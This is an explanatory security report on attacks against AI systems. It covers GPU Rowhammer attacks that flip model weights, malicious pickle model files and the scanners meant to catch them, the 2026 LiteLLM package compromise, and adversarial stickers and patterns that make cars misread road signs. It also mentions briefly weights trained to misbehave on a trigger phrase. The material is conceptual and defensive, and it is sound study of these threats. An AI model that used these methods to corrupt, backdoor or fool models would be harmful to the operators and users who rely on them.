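GPUHammer found flips on only one card, which could have been unusually weak. Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found flips on 16 of 17 A6000s, but on none of the eight from the next generation, Ada. Their improved method produced an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte on the vulnerable cards, compared with 44 for GPUHammer's method. Wan's *GeForge* extended the attack to another model, the RTX 3060, and induced 1,171 flips on it, as Schneier noted in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*.

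These two attacks and GPUBreach targeted the tables that translate a program's addresses into physical locations. A flip in the right entry can point an attacker's program at one of its own translation tables. The program can then rewrite that table to reach any part of the GPU's memory. *GPUBreach* used this access to steal cryptographic keys and read a language model's weights. It also changed one instruction in a mathematical library, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero without altering the weights, so checking only the weights would not have revealed the cause.

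All three attacks could also take over the host, the computer that contains the GPU. An IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the host's main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge could take over the host only if its IOMMU was turned off. GPUBreach could do so with the IOMMU on, because it corrupted data that Nvidia's driver trusted.

ECC still stopped all of these attacks, but not the one in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which activated the target's neighbours far more often than the decoys. With ECC off, it flipped between about 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four GDDR6 cards. At that density, some flips fall close enough together to defeat error correction.

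| Attack | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Strongest effect shown | Does ECC stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined models | Yes |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host with the IOMMU on | Yes |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host with the IOMMU off | Yes |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host with ECC on | No |

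With ECC on, GPUThor reports 94 errors in four banks of an A6000 that the GPU could detect but not correct, and one triple bit flip that it corrected wrongly without reporting an error. Each of the 94 stopped every program on the card and forced a reset. At about one such error an hour, an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for roughly 23 per cent of the time. After less than 18 hours of hammering, the ninth error in one bank made the card eligible for replacement under Nvidia's returns policy, so a dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card.

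The researchers gained control of the host through both kinds of error. The silent error worked even with the IOMMU on, but the detected errors worked only with it off, during the roughly ten milliseconds before the GPU shut the attacking program down. Finding suitable cells took four days, but the attack itself took under two minutes.

Nvidia revised its advice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for scientists, told its members that ECC alone was no longer complete protection. Nvidia recommended combining ECC with an IOMMU, watching for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing how users share GPUs. A driver update cannot fully fix the problem because the flaw is in the hardware.

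The GPUThor researchers found no flips in the newer memory they tested, on Ada cards and a card with HBM. Those chips may not be vulnerable, or their defences may only require a different attack pattern. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which an earlier version of HBM, HBM2, produced flips after around 20,000 activations, so HBM isn't immune in principle. Stronger defences can also create new weaknesses. In *Not so Refreshing*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) exploited a newer Rowhammer protection that briefly blocks access to memory, and slowed other programs by a factor of more than 4.8 on average.

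### Attacks that read instead of altering

Hardware can also leak secrets to an attacker who changes nothing. A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as the time or power it takes, from which an observer can infer hidden data. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Junyi Wei and colleagues used one to steal information about a neural network during training. Their spy program shared the GPU with the network and measured the delays as the GPU switched between the two. They used these delays to infer the network's structure, including the kinds of layers and their settings. They did not recover the weights, but a company may also want to keep a model's design secret.

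An attack like this breaches confidentiality, while GPUHammer violates integrity, which makes GPUHammer's damage easier to detect. A model with a flipped exponent bit fails an accuracy test immediately, but copying a model's design doesn't change how it works. The harm from copying appears later and elsewhere, perhaps in a competitor's product.

Rowhammer attacks often both read and alter data. Nvidia does not publish how it arranges data in memory, so the GPUHammer researchers used small differences in access time to work out which addresses shared a bank. GPUBreach altered memory first and then read the weights directly. The researchers also noticed that how easily a cell flips depends on the data around it, so an attacker might infer a neighbour's data by watching flips in the attacker's own memory. ECC also creates a side channel. In the GPUThor tests, a program that normally finished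 in 4.5 milliseconds took 7.6 when the GPU corrected an error, so the attacker could tell that a bit had flipped.

### From the laboratory to real attacks

TechSpot reported in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting GPUHammer, and the later papers describe experiments on machines the researchers owned or rented. These experiments show that, on particular cards, a program with no special privileges can change other users' data and in some cases take over the computer, but they don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks.

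To damage another customer's model, an attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, with both customers' data in the same memory bank. Nvidia's system for dividing a GPU into separate partitions prevents this, as does renting the whole card to one customer. A malicious program on a single-user machine can still try to attack the host. The largest language models generally run on data-centre GPUs with HBM, on which none of these groups reported a flip. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) outlines a way to flip bits in a model's weights that begins with a malicious prompt, but all the demonstrated attacks required running code on the GPU.

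The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a flipped weight leaves little trace. The copy of the model on disk is still correct, so an operator might restart a misbehaving model, see it recover and never learn the cause. An operator can detect the error by calculating a checksum, a short number that changes if the data change, for the weights in memory and comparing it with the original. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* is therefore too pessimistic when it describes a silent error as "a wrong weight nobody will find". Lin and colleagues list checksums among the possible defences, although an operator has to repeat the check while the model is running.

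GPUHammer enters at the software level, because the attacker only runs a program that the machine's owner allows and never touches the card. It exploits a flaw in the hardware, although switching off ECC exposes that flaw. The effect appears in the model's answers, where it looks like poor training or a faulty file, so the user has no reason to suspect the memory.

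## A model file that runs code when it is opened

To damage a model with GPUHammer, an attacker has to get a program onto the GPU that holds it. Publishing a model file can be easier, because people who want the model will download and open it on their own computers. If the file uses Python's pickle format, opening it can run a program that the attacker has hidden inside. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through something they get from a supplier. Thieves also used this kind of attack in March 2026, when they tampered with LiteLLM, a popular software package for AI developers.

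### How a pickle file rebuilds a model

Training a model is expensive, so developers share trained ones, often through Hugging Face, a website that hosts millions of them. In a computer's memory, a model is a collection of linked objects, including tables of weights, the layers that use them and settings. Saving the model converts these objects into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds them. Pickle, which comes with Python, can save and load almost any Python object. PyTorch, the leading machine-learning library, uses it by default to save model weights.

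A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. The interpreter keeps intermediate results on a pile called a stack. To rebuild a table of weights, it might follow instructions to fetch a named function from a library and place it on the stack, add the values the function needs, then call the function and leave the result on top. At the stop instruction, the interpreter returns the top object, which should be the finished model.

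An attacker can exploit the fetching instruction because it accepts almost any function available to Python, including those that delete files, open network connections or run operating-system commands. The interpreter calls such a function just as it calls one that builds a table of weights. This happens during loading, before anyone has used the model, and the remaining instructions can still produce a working model. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 258 steps in one malicious file from Hugging Face, only two of which involved the attack.

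The documentation for Python's *pickle* warns that the format is not secure and tells users to "only unpickle data you trust". In Howard and Longstaff's terms, this lack of security is a design vulnerability. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings back to 2011, long before people began exchanging large numbers of models with strangers.

### A format that stores only numbers

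Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors in 2022. The company's *Crate safetensors* specifies a file with three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which lists the name, number format, dimensions and position of each table of weights. The numbers themselves fill the rest of the file. For a table with 16 rows and 256 columns of 16-bit numbers, the header points to a block of 8,192 bytes, which the loading program reads as numbers. The format has no instruction for fetching or calling a function, so an attacker cannot use one to run a command.

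The loading program could still contain an ordinary bug, but it has little code where one could go unnoticed. It has about 400 lines, by Hugging Face's count, compared with 210,000 for the software that reads H5, an older model format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that outside auditors found some imprecision in the specification but no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

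Developers give up some convenience by using safetensors. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) points out that they can save only the model's weights in the file, not its structure, so anyone who downloads the weights needs separate code to use them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, argue that this moves the problem of trust to that code without solving it. A script published alongside a safetensors file may be unsafe to run even though the file itself is safe to open.

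Formats that also store a model's structure are harder to secure. Keras, another machine-learning library, has its own format and a "safe mode" that is supposed to block dangerous files. Digregorio and colleagues describe a vulnerability disclosed in early 2025 that let a file in this format run code during loading even with safe mode on.

### How common pickle and malicious files are

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files on Hugging Face and classed 59 per cent as using unsafe formats, including pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories (the folders in which users publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9 per cent. The repositories with pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month in total, but about 1.7 billion of those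 were from repositories that also offered safetensors, so many users may never have opened a pickle file.

Qin and colleagues found a much lower share in 2026, with pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories (9.3 per cent). Their sample included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas Kellas and colleagues had also counted older ones. The two figures therefore suggest that most developers of new models now choose other formats while older pickle files remain online, not that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. The new pickle files still include models from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM, one of which is downloaded 7.2 million times a month.

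Malicious files are rare. Digregorio and colleagues loaded 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 and recorded how each one interacted with the computer. Their system flagged 23 files, about one in 3,400, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. Some ran operating-system commands, and others opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can control the victim's computer. The true number on the site may be higher because the researchers did not inspect the files that passed, and they excluded very large files and those that needed extra software.

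Counts also depend on what researchers call malicious. In a test collection from earlier studies, 18 of the 80 files labelled malicious did little more than print a message. Digregorio and colleagues reclassified these and three others as harmless because they could not compromise the computer. Security researchers often publish such files to prove that an attack is possible, so a count of malicious uploads can include demonstrations as well as real attacks.

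### What scanners catch

Hugging Face runs several scanners on files that users upload. Most scanners for pickle files check the functions that a file fetches against a list of dangerous functions, a list of permitted ones, or both. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan, of 1,051 | Harmless files flagged (%) | Malicious files missed (%) |
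|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7 | 0 |

The percentages cover only the files that each scanner could read, so they overstate how well PickleScan did. Seven of the malicious files had packaging that hid the pickle instructions from all three older scanners. If those seven count as misses, PickleScan missed at least 7.6 per cent of the malicious files.

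A failed scan is most dangerous when the user sees the file labelled safe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face labelled attack files uploaded by the researchers "Safe", although none of its scanners supported their format, Skops. The site also labelled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

Scanners can also fail because they read a file differently from Python. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that got past PickleScan, probably because they used an unusual compression format. The scanner also had trouble with damaged files because it checks that a file is valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python carries out each instruction as it reads it, so an attack near the start can finish before Python reaches the damage.

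False alarms have a different cause. Many harmless image-recognition models use getattr, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it too, so a scanner that judges functions by name alone either flags both uses or allows both. DITTO records what the file would do with each suspicious function and asks a language model whether that looks like normal loading. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano, a small older model from OpenAI, but made no mistakes with one of Google's Gemini models.

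Even a very accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms when malicious files are so rare. If one file in 3,400 is malicious, 100,000 files contain about 29 malicious ones. At DITTO's error rate, roughly 700 harmless files would also trigger an alarm, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real. At PickleScan's rate, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. These estimates may be too pessimistic because the test set contained harmless files that older scanners had wrongly flagged. Still, they help explain why users learn to ignore warnings.

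A restricted loader blocks calls, as a file loads, to any function that isn't on a short approved list. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues found that this default loader could not fully load 219 (15.4 per cent) of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. Some libraries turn it off. PickleBall, a loader built by Kellas and colleagues, identifies which functions each library needs. It stopped all 84 malicious files in their test and loaded 79.8 per cent of 252 harmless ones.

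Digregorio and colleagues' system instead loads the file and watches for actions that loading a model shouldn't require, such as contacting a server. It made no errors on 334 files under their definition of malicious, but it missed 26.2 per cent of the malicious files under the older definition, which counts files that only print messages as malicious.

### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM lets programs send requests to language models from many companies through a single interface. Developers usually install it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, and do so 15 to 20 million times a week. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers' own notice, reports that someone uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI on 24 March, the first at 10:39 UTC. Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both had malicious code in an existing LiteLLM file, proxy_server.py. Version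 1.82.8 also added a new file, litellm_init.pth. Python processes .pth files whenever it starts, so the new file could run its code even if no program used LiteLLM.

The malicious code searched for database passwords, the keys that administrators use to log in to other machines, and credentials for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that resembled LiteLLM's but did not belong to the company. The notice does not include the number of secrets the attackers obtained.

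The maintainers reported in their notice that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more likely to be right, because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself and counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, counting every version, would give only 68,000 in 40 minutes. The number of affected computers is probably lower than 119,000, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

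The attackers appear to have entered through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM used to scan its own software for weaknesses. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read LiteLLM's publishing passwords during a routine scan. LiteLLM's systems fetched Trivy without specifying a version. They also ran every step of testing and publishing in one shared environment, where the scanner could read long-lived passwords that it did not need. The attackers could use those passwords to upload directly to PyPI. They left the public source code on GitHub untouched, so anyone who checked it would have found nothing wrong.

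FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that by 13:03 UTC, after the company had reported the problem, the owner's account had closed the public discussion on GitHub and hundreds of bots were filling it with spam. Datadog Security Labs describes the compromise as part of a larger campaign, TeamPCP, which had already compromised Trivy and several other suppliers. Three days later it reached telnyx, a Python package for telephone services. Credentials stolen through one package can give the attackers access to another, which they can use to steal more.

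### Ordinary remedies and their limits

The attackers would have stolen the same passwords if LiteLLM had been a package for drawing charts instead of AI software. A malicious pickle file doesn't depend on machine learning either, because its harmful code runs before the model makes any prediction, whether the weights are excellent or random. Banerjee and colleagues likewise separate attacks on a model's algorithm or training data from attacks on the surrounding software and hardware, and count malicious packages among the software attacks.

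Familiar software defences therefore work, including pinning, which tells an installer to accept only a particular version. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image pinned its packages. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. It recommends lock files, which record each package's version and a checksum so that the installer will reject an altered copy. It also suggests waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day delay would have avoided both malicious versions, although it can also hold up urgent security fixes.

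PyPI accepted the malicious uploads because they came with genuine credentials. Signing would have helped only if the attackers had not also obtained the signing key. LiteLLM has begun signing its Docker images and adopted a PyPI system that replaces permanent passwords with short-lived ones. It is also separating testing, security scans and publishing, so that a compromised scanner cannot reach the release credentials. People who download models can isolate them in a similar way by opening unfamiliar files on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords.

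These defences don't help if someone has trained the weights to misbehave, for example when a certain phrase appears in the input. The attacker can publish such a model as a safetensors file, which contains no code for a scanner to find. According to Hugging Face's specification, the loader does not check the values in the tables, and no list of forbidden numbers could separate good weights from bad ones. A valid signature would prove only that the user received the file exactly as the attacker published it. Isolation would protect the user's computer during loading, but not someone who later relied on the model's answers.

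The malicious pickle file is a software-level attack at all three points. It enters as a download, exploits a format that can call almost any function, and harms the computer that opens it. The LiteLLM attack was also at the software level, but the flaws were in the project's release procedures and in how its users installed updates. Its harm can spread to every account the stolen passwords give access to.

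## Altered road signs that cars misread

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. It attacks the model's prediction, unlike a malicious model file, which does its damage before the model makes any prediction. In the best-known example, from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. A neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in most of the frames, although any driver would still have seen a stop sign.

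NIST classifies altering a road sign so that a car misreads it as an "evasion" attack. Signs that carry written commands for an AI system work differently, because the system reads the words correctly. Stickers placed on road signs have mostly failed to fool commercially sold cars, while pictures that make a car detect a sign where there is none have been more successful.

### Finding a small change that flips the answer

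To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Let *x* be that list, *f*(*x*) the model's answer and *δ* a list of changes, one for each pixel. An attacker who wants the answer *t* looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖*δ*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*.

The bars stand for a measure of size, such as the largest change to any one pixel. An attacker who would accept any wrong answer only needs *f*(*x* + *δ*) to differ from the right one.

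The problem is hard to solve in this form because the label flips abruptly as the pixels change. The model's loss, *J*, which measures how far the model's output is from a chosen label *t*, changes gradually. Eykholt and colleagues therefore began by minimising *λ*‖*δ*‖ + *J*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *t*) instead. The number *λ* sets how much weight the attacker gives to keeping the change *δ* small.

The attacker can take the rest of the method from training, which uses the gradient of the loss. The gradient shows how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each weight changes. An attacker with a copy of the model keeps the weights fixed and calculates the gradient for the pixels instead.

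Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image-recognition networks in 2013, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*. Changes too small for people to notice produced wrong labels, and many of the altered pictures also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately. A year later Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a much quicker way to make such pictures, the fast gradient sign method. It takes a single step:

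*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *J*(*x*, *y*)).

Here *y* is the correct label and ∇ₓ *J* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same small amount *ε*, whichever increases the loss. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, credits this work with showing that linear changes are enough to fool deep networks.

A model simpler than a neural network shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight and adds the results. A positive total means "stop sign". The weights have an average size of 0.1, ignoring their signs. The attacker lowers every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the score by 0.001 on average, and together they reduce it by

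10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10.

No pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Yet if the model turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a fall from 5 to −5 cuts the probability of a stop sign from 99.3 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.1, which is why ordinary camera noise does so little harm. The attack also needs many pixels, since with only 100 the attacker could shift the score by just 0.1. Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly for small changes to the input.

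### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker at the roadside cannot edit the car's pixels. Eykholt and colleagues list the difficulties: a camera may not register very faint changes, a printer cannot reproduce every colour, the attacker has no control over the background, and the sign's apparent size and angle change as the car approaches. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, searches for one set of changes that works across many photographs of the sign:

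minimise *λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + *N* + average of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M* · *δ*)), *t*).

The mask *M* restricts the changes to chosen areas of the sign, and *N* penalises colours that a printer would reproduce inaccurately. The average covers photographs *xᵢ* taken from different distances and angles, some of them digitally cropped or brightened. *Tᵢ* rotates and scales the sticker to match the sign in each photograph.

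The researchers first let the search alter any part of the sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places. This showed where the network was most sensitive. They then shaped the mask to cover those places and look like graffiti, and ran the search again. Drivers are used to graffiti on signs and tend to ignore it.

The researchers attacked two of their own networks. One, trained on 17 common American signs, classified 91 per cent of its test pictures correctly. The other, trained mainly on German signs, classified 95.7 per cent correctly. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the network read the stop sign as the speed limit the researchers had chosen.

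| Alteration | Network | Photographs from fixed positions (%) | Video from a moving car (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign | American | 100 | 100 |
| Stickers spelling "LOVE" and "HATE" | American | 66.7 | Not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100 | 84.8 |
| Abstract stickers | German | 80 | 87.5 |

The photographs came from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the video, the researchers drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone on the car and checked every tenth frame. Some attacks succeeded only narrowly. From five feet away and 45 degrees to the side, the American network gave the speed limit a confidence of 37 per cent and the stop sign 31 per cent.

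The attack was easier in this experiment because the researchers had full access to the networks' weights and cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped at random instead, the share of pictures given the chosen wrong label fell to about 70 per cent for the American network and 60 per cent for the German one. Most of the remaining pictures got another wrong label.

Cropping matters because a car's software has to find a sign in a street scene before reading it. Programs that do both are called detectors. Lu and colleagues tested the altered signs on existing detectors and found that the signs didn't fool them (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Eykholt's group soon reported an improved version of RP2 that fooled a detector, YOLO.

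### From a misread frame to a missed stop

A detector's error does not necessarily change how the car behaves, because a car that misses a distant sign may still detect it in time. *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences and identified two gaps that an attack has to cross. The first is between what an attacker can do in the street, such as attaching a sticker, and the pixel values that fool the model. The second is between the model's error and the car's behaviour.

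They call research on these gaps "semantic" AI security. Here "semantic" means that a fault in one AI component has a meaningful effect on the whole vehicle, whereas Libicki uses the word for attacks that feed a system falsehoods. A sticker that fools a network in the laboratory fits his description well, but it may not have a meaningful effect on the vehicle.

Only a quarter of the papers tested the whole driving system. Shen and colleagues tested one in a simulator against RP2 and two other attacks that hide stop signs, using five speeds, three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. All three attacks fooled the detector about as often as in the original papers. But RP2 and one of the others never made the car run the stop sign, and the third, ShapeShifter, did so only at 10 mph. The car had usually detected the sign from farther away, and its tracking software, which follows objects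 from frame to frame, kept the sign in memory after the detector lost it. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter hid the sign for enough frames that the tracker dropped it.

### Tests on cars that people can buy

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested sign-hiding attacks on four recent car models from leading brands. They used RP2 and two other published methods, building each attack separately on two publicly available detectors because carmakers keep their own software secret. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and checked whether the dashboard displayed it.

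The car displayed the sign every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and never displayed it in the other two. Both failures involved the stop sign and the same car, and one came from RP2. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar models. One of the methods had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car, but none of these four.

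Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the cars store signs in memory. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software discards an object within about three seconds of losing track of it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location.

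Storing detected signs in memory makes real signs harder to hide and false ones easier to plant. Suppose a sign stays in view for *m* periods, each long enough for the car to store it, and the attack works independently in each period with probability *p*. To hide a real sign, the attack must work in every period, which happens with probability *pᵐ*. To plant a false sign, it must work at least once, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵐ*. If *p* is one half and *m* is five, the attacker hides a real sign about 3 per cent of the time and plants a false one about 97 per cent of the time.

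The researchers applied a refined version of this formula to measurements of earlier attacks. RP2 hid a stop sign from the detector it was designed for in 56.8 per cent of frames, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign throughout the approach was only 6.6 per cent. The formula probably underestimates that chance because it treats the periods as independent, when the same sticker in the same light may well work in all of them or in none.

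Memory cannot fully explain the attacks' failures on the road. The only car they fooled was one of the three that remember signs, and the car without memory was never fooled. Attacks built on public detectors may not carry over to the systems manufacturers use.

The prediction about false signs has held up better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that resemble street art or logos but that detectors classify as signs. They tested the pictures on two production cars from leading brands, driving past ten times in each arrangement. In 97 per cent of passes, the car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign that did not exist. They checked only the display, so the test doesn't show whether either car would have braked. In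 a simulator, a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten trials.

Ma and colleagues also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21 per cent thought the false stop sign was real, compared with 90 per cent for a genuine one. In a further test, when the generator left out the word "STOP", only 19 per cent of people recognised a stop sign, but the detectors still found one in 82 per cent of the images. Leaving out the usual shape reduced the detectors' figure to 62 per cent. People seem to rely mainly on the word, and detectors more on shape and colour.

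### Physical tests in 2026

Experiments published in 2026 extended these attacks to new materials and targets, though researchers used their own models and test vehicles instead of production cars. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted a small spinning fan with infrared lights in front of real signs. Many camera sensors detect infrared light, which people cannot see, so the spinning lights draw a pattern on the camera's image. With a full circle of light, one network misread a stop sign in every frame from 5 to 20 metres away. Another misread it in 41 per cent of frames at 5 metres and in all frames from 10 metres on. Both networks read the sign correctly with the lights off.

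An attacker can switch the fan on for one particular car and then off again, which is impossible with a sticker. The attack works only in dim light, when the camera's exposure is long enough to cover at least one full turn of the fan. One proposed defence is an infrared filter on the lens.

Older sticker attacks still work on undefended networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two RP2 strips covered about 19 per cent of a real 35 mph sign. Four ordinary networks, each tested at four distances of up to 4.6 metres, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After a new kind of training that draws on models of both images and text, they read it correctly in 12 of 16. The attacker had not designed the strips to beat that defence, so the second result may overstate how well it works.

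Other experiments used patterns instead of signs. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a sequence of patterns on a phone screen steered a test vehicle left, right or straight ahead, although its instructions were always to go straight. The vehicle followed the whole sequence at both test locations. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that black and white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle. A system with two cameras estimates distance by matching the same point in both views, and repeated stripes create many possible false matches.

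Fooling the detector still does not always change what the car does. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a detector mistook patterns on pedestrians' T-shirts for stop signs. Several of the patterns often fooled the detector but did not make the vehicle stop, and the paper leaves the reason to future work.

### Physical entry without touching the machine

Shen and colleagues sort attacks by how they reach the AI component. Physical-layer attacks tamper with what the sensors receive. Some change the surroundings, with stickers, oddly shaped objects or a board held up by a drone. Others target the sensor, with lasers, false satellite signals or sounds that disturb a camera's stabiliser. Cyber-layer attacks need access to the system's internals or its development environment, for example to plant malware or a backdoor. Of the attacks they surveyed, 63 per cent changed the surroundings, 28 per cent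 targeted a sensor and 11 per cent were cyber-layer attacks, with a little overlap.

In the 1990s, a "physical" attack meant an attack on the machine, but the word has a different meaning here. Shen and colleagues count a sticker on a stop sign as a physical attack, though it is not a hardware-level attack because the car is untouched. One attack in their survey, in which the attacker sticks a translucent film with coloured spots on the camera's lens, would be both physical and hardware-level.

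### A faulty program or a false picture of the road

Specialists could reasonably classify the altered stop sign as an attack on software or on perception. The case for software is that a model's weights are as much a part of the program as its code. If a carmaker learned that a few stickers could make its cars read a stop sign as a speed limit of 45, it would call this a defect and try to fix it by retraining the model. The faulty rule also came from training that people set up, even though nobody wrote the rule itself.

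The argument for classifying altered road signs as a perception-level attack is that the car's program runs as written. The arithmetic is correct, the attacker has no access to the car, and no unauthorised command runs. But the car reaches a false conclusion about the road, much as the power station in Libicki's earthquake example would about an earthquake.

*Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man in Denver who traps driverless taxis by placing ordinary cones around them. The taxis recognise the cones correctly and treat the area as closed, as they are programmed to do. Their only error is treating an unauthorised closure as a real one, and a human driver might make the same mistake. A well-made counterfeit stop sign would also fool both drivers and cars. The stickers on altered signs fool the car's neural network but not the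 driver, so they must exploit something peculiar to the network.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that this peculiarity comes from the data. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including what they call "non-robust features", which people cannot make sense of and a tiny change can reverse. For example, a faint texture might be more common in pictures of cats than of dogs. A model that uses it will usually be right, but adding the texture to a picture of a dog can make the model label it a cat.

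They supported this view with two experiments. In the first, they altered pictures so that a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on those pictures with the wrong labels. To a person, the training set would have looked like dogs labelled "cat". The new network still did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are useful in the real world. In the second, they removed the fragile patterns from the training pictures, and networks trained on the result were harder to fool but less accurate. The theory also explains why one altered picture can fool several models, since models trained on similar data will learn similar patterns.

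Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He made altered pictures that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that use real patterns in the data from "adversarial bugs", which it describes as blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) challenges the claim that people cannot understand the patterns, citing experiments in which people who saw altered images guessed the machine's label well above chance.

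The two accounts are compatible, because each may be right about some examples, and both place the weakness in the trained model. They imply different remedies. Retraining may remove a blind spot that is specific to one set of weights, although the new weights will probably have others. A model that relies on fragile but real patterns has learned what it was trained to learn, so its makers have to change what they train it to do and accept some loss of accuracy.

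### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training changes what the makers ask for. At each step, the computer looks for the most damaging small change to each training picture and then adjusts the weights to give the right answer anyway:

minimise over *θ* the average of [maximum over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *J*(*f_θ*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)].

Here *θ* stands for the weights, and *ε* limits how much each pixel's value may change. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the usual limit is 8 out of 255. The inner search normally repeats the fast gradient step several times at a smaller step size.

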